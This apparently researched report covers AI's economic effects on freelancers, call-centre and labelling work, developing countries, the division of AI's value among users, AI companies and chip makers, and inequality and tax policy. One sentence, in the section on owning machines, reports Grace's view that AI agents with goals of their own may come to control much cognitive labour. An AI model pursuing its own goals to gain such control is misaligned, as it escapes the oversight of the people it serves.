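By 2025 the kinds of work offered to freelancers were changing, as well as the amount. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared adverts on Upwork with a sample of ChatGPT conversations. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the conversations but about 1.3 percent of the adverts. Between early 2023 and early 2025, adverts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as adverts overall.

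In 43 of the 63 kinds of work examined, demand changed as expected if people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring. Work shrank relative to the rest of Upwork if it was common in ChatGPT, and grew if it was rare there. The other 20 didn't fit. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace, but that doesn't necessarily mean there were more jobs. If the total number of adverts fell by a quarter, a category whose share grew by a third would have as many adverts as before.

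The best news for freelancers is in jobs that ask for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve what an AI has produced. Clients offered about 52 percent more for these projects than for other fixed-price projects of the same kind in the same month. On hourly contracts, they bought 41 percent more hours but offered only 1.5 percent more per hour, so freelancers who get these contracts earn more mainly by working more. Chin and colleagues, who made this comparison, work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit if AI seems to create work for freelancers. The comparison also doesn't show whether the bigger projects make up for the small ones that disappeared.

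### How prices fall

A seller can lose income through lower prices or fewer jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports research in which translators' earnings fell without much change in prices, which means they lost jobs. Freelancers in Bangladesh describe falling prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 of them in mid-2025, 25 of whom were students. One recalled an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but said that by the time of the interview people were doing it for one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then design templates and AI.

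Another said that clients offer less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." A freelancer who believes this may accept the lower price even if the client is wrong. Clients also do the easy part themselves. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These clients no longer hire a beginner who could have done the first 60 percent.

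Twenty-one of the 30 used AI in their own work, and 13 of these said it was replacing freelancers. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind". Each person has to use AI to keep up, but when everyone does, the work takes less time and clients pay less for it. This resembles the contests in which both sides have AI help. The evidence for the bind is only suggestive, since just three people directly described pressure on prices and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. Most of those who expected AI to replace people thought it would replace somebody else, usually beginners or people in another line of work.

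### Why call-centre figures disagree

Support agents with an AI assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. At that rate, a call centre needs 13 percent fewer hours for the same number of problems, and employment holds steady only if customers bring 15 percent more problems. Demand for support may not grow that much, because people don't have more trouble with their bills when answers get cheaper. But companies that used to hide their phone number to save money might start to answer more calls.

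Call-centre employment is falling slowly worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts it 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. Revelio, which sells workforce data, has figures for 70 quarters since 2009, and employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. That contrast makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes specific to call centres.

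Contact centres and related office services in the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call-centre labour, employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before, according to Quiambao (2026) in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*. The industry expects growth to slow to about 3 percent in 2026.

Both sets of figures could be right. If companies cut call-centre jobs in America and send some of the remaining work to Manila, employment can fall worldwide while rising in the Philippines. The Philippine figure also includes office services besides call centres, which may be growing faster. It covers 2025, while Revelio's data run into 2026 and show the steepest fall in the latest quarter. It also comes from an industry association, which has an interest in telling clients and recruits that business is good.

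Growth also doesn't rule out that AI has displaced some workers. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan points out that firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and that they might have hired more people without AI.

Call-centre workers who leave don't usually move up. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Employers plan further savings, and the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If costs fell by 50 percent, clients would have to buy twice as much support for their spending to stay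 the same.

### People who train the models

AI also creates some cheap cognitive work, because developers need people to label data and correct models' answers. But India had only about 70,000 labellers in 2021, compared with 1.68 million people in Philippine contact centres and related services, so labelling could absorb only a small part of a large fall in outsourcing. Banerjee and Hamza cite a forecast of more than $860 million for the whole Asian labelling market in 2025. At India's 2021 revenue of roughly $3,600 per worker, that would support about 240,000 jobs.

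Many labellers work on short contracts or are paid by the task, so they bear the risk when a project ends. Some spend their days looking at violent and abusive material to train models to recognise it. Banerjee and Hamza cite a 2025 investigation by the labour-rights group Equidem that documented severe psychological harm among labellers and content moderators, who had weak protection and few ways to complain.

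Paid work labelling data and correcting models will probably shift towards specialists. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, which is why the job pays badly, and a model can now do it too. But only someone who knows the law can find the mistake in a model's legal argument. As models improve, fewer people know enough to correct them, and those people can charge more. This would raise average pay while shutting out the workers who used to label photographs. Specialists may eventually lose work to models too, since the agents in *AutoDataBench* could already write usable training tasks for other models. Reliable figures on pay and employment in this work are scarce, so it's hard to say how far the shift has gone.

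### A route out of poverty

India and the Philippines built large industries by selling office work to richer countries, and Kenya has tried to follow them. AI threatens this source of higher pay because it undercuts these workers' one dependable advantage, their lower price. A Kenyan graduate can compete with an American who charges $40 an hour to write letters, but not with a model that writes one for 16 cents.

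The jobs most at risk are also the ones that people start with. Revelio cites research by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which found that office jobs exposed to automation are a small part of employment in lower-income countries but have been an important route to steady work for women and young people. Newcomers who miss out on these jobs also miss the training, as junior staff in rich countries do, but a young Bangladeshi has fewer other employers to turn to. Eighteen of the 30 freelancers in Hasan's study helped support their families. Kenya could lose more than India if entry-level jobs disappear, because India's firms already have experienced staff and long-standing clients.

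Another danger is a bill in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, which aims to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Punongbayan warns that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any such rule takes effect.

The hopeful case is that AI removes other barriers that kept these workers in low-paid jobs, of which language was one of the main ones. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that call-centre workers in Davao City use AI to improve their grammar and reply faster. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the growth of offshore work may be a modern version of what happened on eBay, where better translation increased exports. An accountant in Manila who can write to clients in flawless German can sell her services in Germany.

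Punongbayan thinks the Philippines' best chance is in specialised services such as financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated systems. These pay better because they require knowledge and judgement, so a call-centre worker can't simply move into them. He wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships, and he wants training programmes to be judged by whether trainees get jobs and what they earn.

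The Philippine industry's own forecasts show how much depends on demand. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives two scenarios for the whole outsourcing sector. The last row of the table is revenue divided by the number of workers.

| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
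| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker rises by about a tenth in both scenarios, so the industry isn't counting on a dramatic move into better-paid work. The scenarios differ in how much client spending grows. If it grows by 25 percent, the sector adds 250,000 jobs, and if it grows by 7 percent, the sector loses 40,000. A rise of a tenth in revenue per worker over three years is a cautious guess, given that the head of TaskUs expects AI agents to cut support costs by a quarter or more. If revenue per worker rose by 30 percent instead, the sector would have about 70,000 fewer jobs than in 2025, even with the faster growth in spending.

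## Who keeps the gains: users, AI companies and owners of capital

When AI takes over a translation that used to cost $60, the money the translator loses may go to the customer, the business that sells the translation, the AI company, or the owners of the chips and data centres. How much each gets depends mostly on which of them face competition.

### How a saving divides

Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a translation, and a human translator used to charge $60. The consumer surplus, the difference between these amounts, was $40. Now a translation firm does the job with AI and pays an editor $20 to check it. The AI company spends $5 on computing power, of which $3 is profit for the owners of the chips and data centre.

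| Who gets the $100 of value | Only AI companies compete | AI companies and translation firms compete | Only translation firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $40 | $65 | $40 |
| Translation firm | $30 | $5 | $5 |
| AI company | $5 | $5 | $30 |
| Owners of chips and data centres | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Editor's pay and running costs | $22 | $22 | $22 |

The price falls from $60 to $35 only if translation firms and AI companies both face competition. Otherwise the customer pays as much as before, and either the translation firm or the AI company keeps the saving. In every case, the person who works on the translation gets $20 instead of $60.

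Businesses that use AI seem to have kept much of the saving at first. Stevens estimated that for every dollar they cut from freelance platforms, they spent at most 30 cents more on AI. After paying any wages for staff who now do the work with AI, they could keep the rest or pass it on to customers. Those staff may not have gained much, since Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on Danish workers' pay.

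### What AI is worth to its users

Economists can measure the surplus from a free service by asking people how much money they would want for giving it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The annual total was $116 billion in July 2025, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

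Most users value AI at far less than the average of $124.50 a month. Half would give it up for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. If we count each of them at $500, they account for $60 of the average, so about an eighth of users get nearly half of the benefit. In slides on an earlier survey, from 2024, Collis reports that 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

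Frequent users value AI most. Income makes little difference to how much people value it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no link with having a college degree. This is mildly encouraging for equality, because a dollar matters more to a poor person. If poor users would want nearly as much money as rich ones to give up AI, it may be doing more for them. But the choice was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if offered real money. Nearly half of the users also said they used AI for work, where an employer may get some of the benefit.

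Users seem to keep most of the value of consumer AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson compare a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue for the main providers. On those figures, users got 93 percent of the combined value. The comparison is little guide to who gains from AI that businesses buy, which is now a huge market. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than the leading providers' worldwide consumer revenue in all of 2025, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at $14.2 billion.

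Income statistics miss most of what users gain from free services. If someone stops paying an accountant $60 for help with a tax form and gets the same help from a free chatbot, the statistics record the accountant's loss but not the taxpayer's gain. GDP also misses this gain because it counts services at the price people pay for them. Official figures can therefore make AI look worse for equality than it is, especially when AI helps people who had no help before.

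### How much the companies keep

Innovators have usually kept little of the value they created. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. They got about 7 percent at first, but that share shrank by roughly 20 percent a year, which would leave them with 2 to 3 percent after five years. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

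Investors have overlooked this before. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era companies could have kept 90 percent of the surplus they created, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion. The shares rose by close to that amount between 1995 and 2000, shortly before many of them collapsed.

Investors in AI also expect enormous profits. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). If investors want annual profits equal to a twentieth of that value, Anthropic needs to earn $65 billion a year.

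Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026. Its official result was a loss of $80 billion, but most of this was a paper loss. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules count a rise in the notes' value as a loss to the company. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 was also an accounting charge.

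Anthropic's finances have improved quickly. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing power, so investors were in effect paying part of its customers' bills. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2 for every dollar spent on computing power, and it made its first operating profit. Revenue then grew from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) describes this as slower growth than in the previous quarter.

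Chip makers have kept much more. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of advanced AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in the three months to late October 2026, as much as Anthropic would need to earn in a year. About 56% of NVIDIA's sales revenue was profit. Anthropic spent 48% of its second-quarter revenue on computing power.

Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power regardless of its sales. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts, 70 percent of which Anthropic can't cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. If rivals force Anthropic to cut its prices, its customers gain and its shareholders lose, but its suppliers still get paid.

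### What keeps prices down

Ordinary users can easily switch between AI companies. People in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 2.6 AI products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. A company that charged much more than the others for similar help would probably lose customers.

Open-weight models also limit prices, because any company with the hardware can run one and sell access to it. AI companies can therefore charge a lot only for things that open-weight models can't yet do. The price of a given ability has been falling so fast that they may lose this advantage much sooner than the innovators Nordhaus studied did.

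Businesses find it harder to switch because a company that has built its software around one model has to test everything again before using another. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) add in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that a few companies control the phone systems, office software and online platforms through which people reach AI. If those companies also sell AI, a better rival may struggle to reach customers.

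Competition between AI companies also doesn't guarantee that users get the savings. If the companies need the same scarce chips, they bid up the price, and part of the profit they lose goes to chip makers instead of users. Users gain most when AI companies compete and both chips and electricity are plentiful.

Athey and Scott Morton use a mathematical model to work out how an AI company without rivals would charge businesses. The company can set a usage fee, such as a price per token, and an access fee, such as a yearly licence. A high usage fee makes the businesses' products more expensive. A high access fee stops some businesses from starting up, so customers have less choice. If a government limits only one of the fees, the company raises the other, so regulators would have to control both.

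### Countries that import AI

Most countries buy their AI from companies abroad, so the profits leave the country. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, this can make the importing country poorer overall. Businesses there adopt AI to save money, without considering that the workers it displaces move into other jobs and push down wages there. If the foreign supplier charges high fees, consumers may get little of the saving. For example, a Philippine company that replaces its call-centre staff with an American AI model pays a foreign company instead of local workers.

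Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also estimate that rich countries gain more from AI. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect AI to increase growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. They attribute this to differences in the kinds of work countries do, their preparedness, and their access to data and technology. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate that AI already saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year. They find that in developing economies, AI use is mostly limited to a small group of professionals and spreads less easily where English isn't an official language.

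### Owning machines instead of hiring people

Most people live by selling their labour. If AI could do nearly all of that work more cheaply than people can, businesses would buy computing power instead of hiring, and income would move from workers to the owners of capital such as data centres, software and land.

Suppose a country's income is $100, of which workers get $60 and owners of capital get $40. If AI raises total income to $120 but the capital share rises from 40 to 50 percent, workers still get $60 and owners get all of the growth. If total income rose to $150 with the same split, workers would get $75 and be better off despite their smaller share. Athey and Scott Morton quote Nordhaus, in whose model "Capital eventually gets virtually all the cake", yet workers' income still grows very fast. They ask how much good that income will do workers if the things capital produces stay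 expensive.

This shift raises concerns about power as well as income. Until now, rich people have found it easier to buy machines than talent, because outstanding people are rare, hard to recognise and often have their own goals. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started earlier than SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If AI becomes better than the best engineers, anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of it. Talented people without money would then lose their main way of competing with those who have it.

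Workers would also lose the power to strike or to leave for a better job. Governments would have less practical reason to keep people educated and healthy, since the economy and the army would no longer depend on them. Citizens could still vote, but only a minority of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes a related change in who controls thinking. Everyone is born with one brain, and although most people sell much of its work to an employer, they keep some to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. A chief executive may direct a million times as much thinking as one employee, but the thinking people keep for themselves still adds up to a large part of the world's total. Once machines can think, a company or government can own as much cognitive labour as it can pay for. Grace expects ordinary people to find it harder to understand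 what is going on when so much more thinking is directed against them. She also thinks AI agents with goals of their own may end up controlling much of the new cognitive labour.

A free chatbot gives everyone some help with thinking, but that may not be enough for people whose richer opponents can buy far more, such as a tenant in a dispute with a landlord. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers an extreme case in which a few companies control a large part of the world's cognitive labour and could punish a business or a whole country by cutting off its access. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and says it depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the best models, so he sees competition policy as one of the most important safeguards.

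Competition could also be a partial answer to the argument about income. If many companies offer equally good AI, none can charge much more than it costs to run, and thinking becomes cheap for everyone. But people who have lost their wages still need money for housing and food, which AI may not make much cheaper. Competition between AI companies also doesn't spread ownership of land, energy and chips.

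Ordinary people can buy shares in some AI companies, but only about a third of American adults hold any investments outside retirement accounts. Owning shares also doesn't always bring control. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep running the company through a special class of shares, even though the public now owns part of it.

### Smaller wage gaps and larger wealth gaps

AI could make wages more equal and wealth less equal at the same time. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) estimated both effects in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper, using data on 28,588 British workers. AI can do a large share of the work of about 60 percent of people near the top of the income distribution, but only 15 percent of those near the bottom. High earners therefore have more wages to lose. They also own the most wealth, and much of it is in assets such as shares, which would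 benefit from AI.

The economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 100 when one person has everything.

| Technology | Change in wage Gini | Change in wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 points | +7.18 points |
| Earlier automation of routine work | +2.05 points | +6.89 points |

The fall in wage inequality depends on AI replacing high earners' work rather than helping with it. When Rockall and colleagues assume that AI also makes many high earners more productive, wage inequality falls less and may not fall at all, while wealth inequality still rises a lot. A lawyer who owns shares might lose some salary but make it up in dividends, while a cleaner with no savings would gain only from a small rise in wages.

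Rockall and colleagues estimate that taxing capital would reduce these gaps but also sharply lower output and wages. In a version of their model where firms decide how much AI to adopt, a 15 percent capital tax lowers the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, after the government distributes the revenue. It also lowers output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent, because firms invest less and adopt less AI.

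### Which taxes spread the gains

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, look for taxes that would leave every group of workers better off. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that sharing the gains will "involve taxes on people like me". Their model has three kinds of workers. AI can replace some, such as translators and routine coders, while others, such as software architects, can help to build it. The third group, which includes nurses and teachers, can neither be replaced by AI nor help to build it, and their pay rises in line with the economy.

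Workers whom AI can replace have to compete with its price, so their pay falls as AI improves. Pay for the people who can build AI rises faster than the economy grows. The table applies the model's formulas to a simple case with no third group and equal numbers in the other two. Firms first find AI worth using when its productivity is 1, and everyone's pay is 100 at that point.

| AI's productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Average pay | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax that shares the gains equally |
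|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 125 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 167 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 213 | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to protect replaceable workers from a pay cut rises at first, then falls once the builders' pay has grown so much that a smaller share of it is enough. If a government wants everyone to gain equally, the tax has to keep rising. Retraining moves individuals into the better-paid group but doesn't change the ratio between the two groups' pay, which depends only on the technology.

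If a single company controls AI, it charges more and sells less than competing companies would. Firms then replace fewer workers, so pay is more equal, but the economy is smaller. At first, a tax on the company's profit can't cover workers' losses, because the losses start before the profit becomes large. In the simple case, even the entire profit wouldn't cover them until AI was almost six times as productive as when firms started to use it. Jackson and Kanik find that workers do best if the government restores competition, for example by capping the price, and also taxes the people who gain.

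At current profits, taxing only AI companies would probably raise little. Anthropic's entire adjusted profit for the first half of 2026, divided equally among Americans aged 18 to 64, would have come to about $8 each. NVIDIA's profit from a single quarter would have come to about $317 each. Jackson and Kanik say a tax on the gains from building AI should cover the owners of chips, data centres, energy and other scarce inputs, as well as highly paid engineers.

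They assume that people work just as much when taxes rise, so redistribution costs the economy nothing. Rockall and colleagues estimate a high cost because they assume that a tax on capital discourages investment. The true cost is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on what a government taxes. Profits that exist only because a company has no competitors are a better target than new data centres, because taxing them discourages investment less. A country that imports all its AI has a harder problem, because most of the engineers, owners and profits it would like to tax are abroad.

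### Public or subsidised access

Governments could also pay for people to use AI. A $20 monthly plan for each of the 115 million American users would cost about $28 billion a year. About a quarter of users already have a paid plan, so around $7 billion would go to them. European subsidies for home help also went partly to people who already had it.

Cash might also help many people more than a subscription would. Half of American users would give up all their AI tools for about $11 a month, so they would probably rather have the $20, unless the paid version is much more useful than what they have now. Subsidising a subscription makes more sense for people with a specific and expensive need, such as a tenant facing eviction who has to get through hundreds of pages of documents.

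The trials of free AI advice in Kenya and AI tutors in Tennessee suggest that paying for access is often not enough. The large gains in Sierra Leone came from teacher-led lessons, so a government that wants to help people who are behind may get better results by paying for a teacher or adviser as well as the AI.
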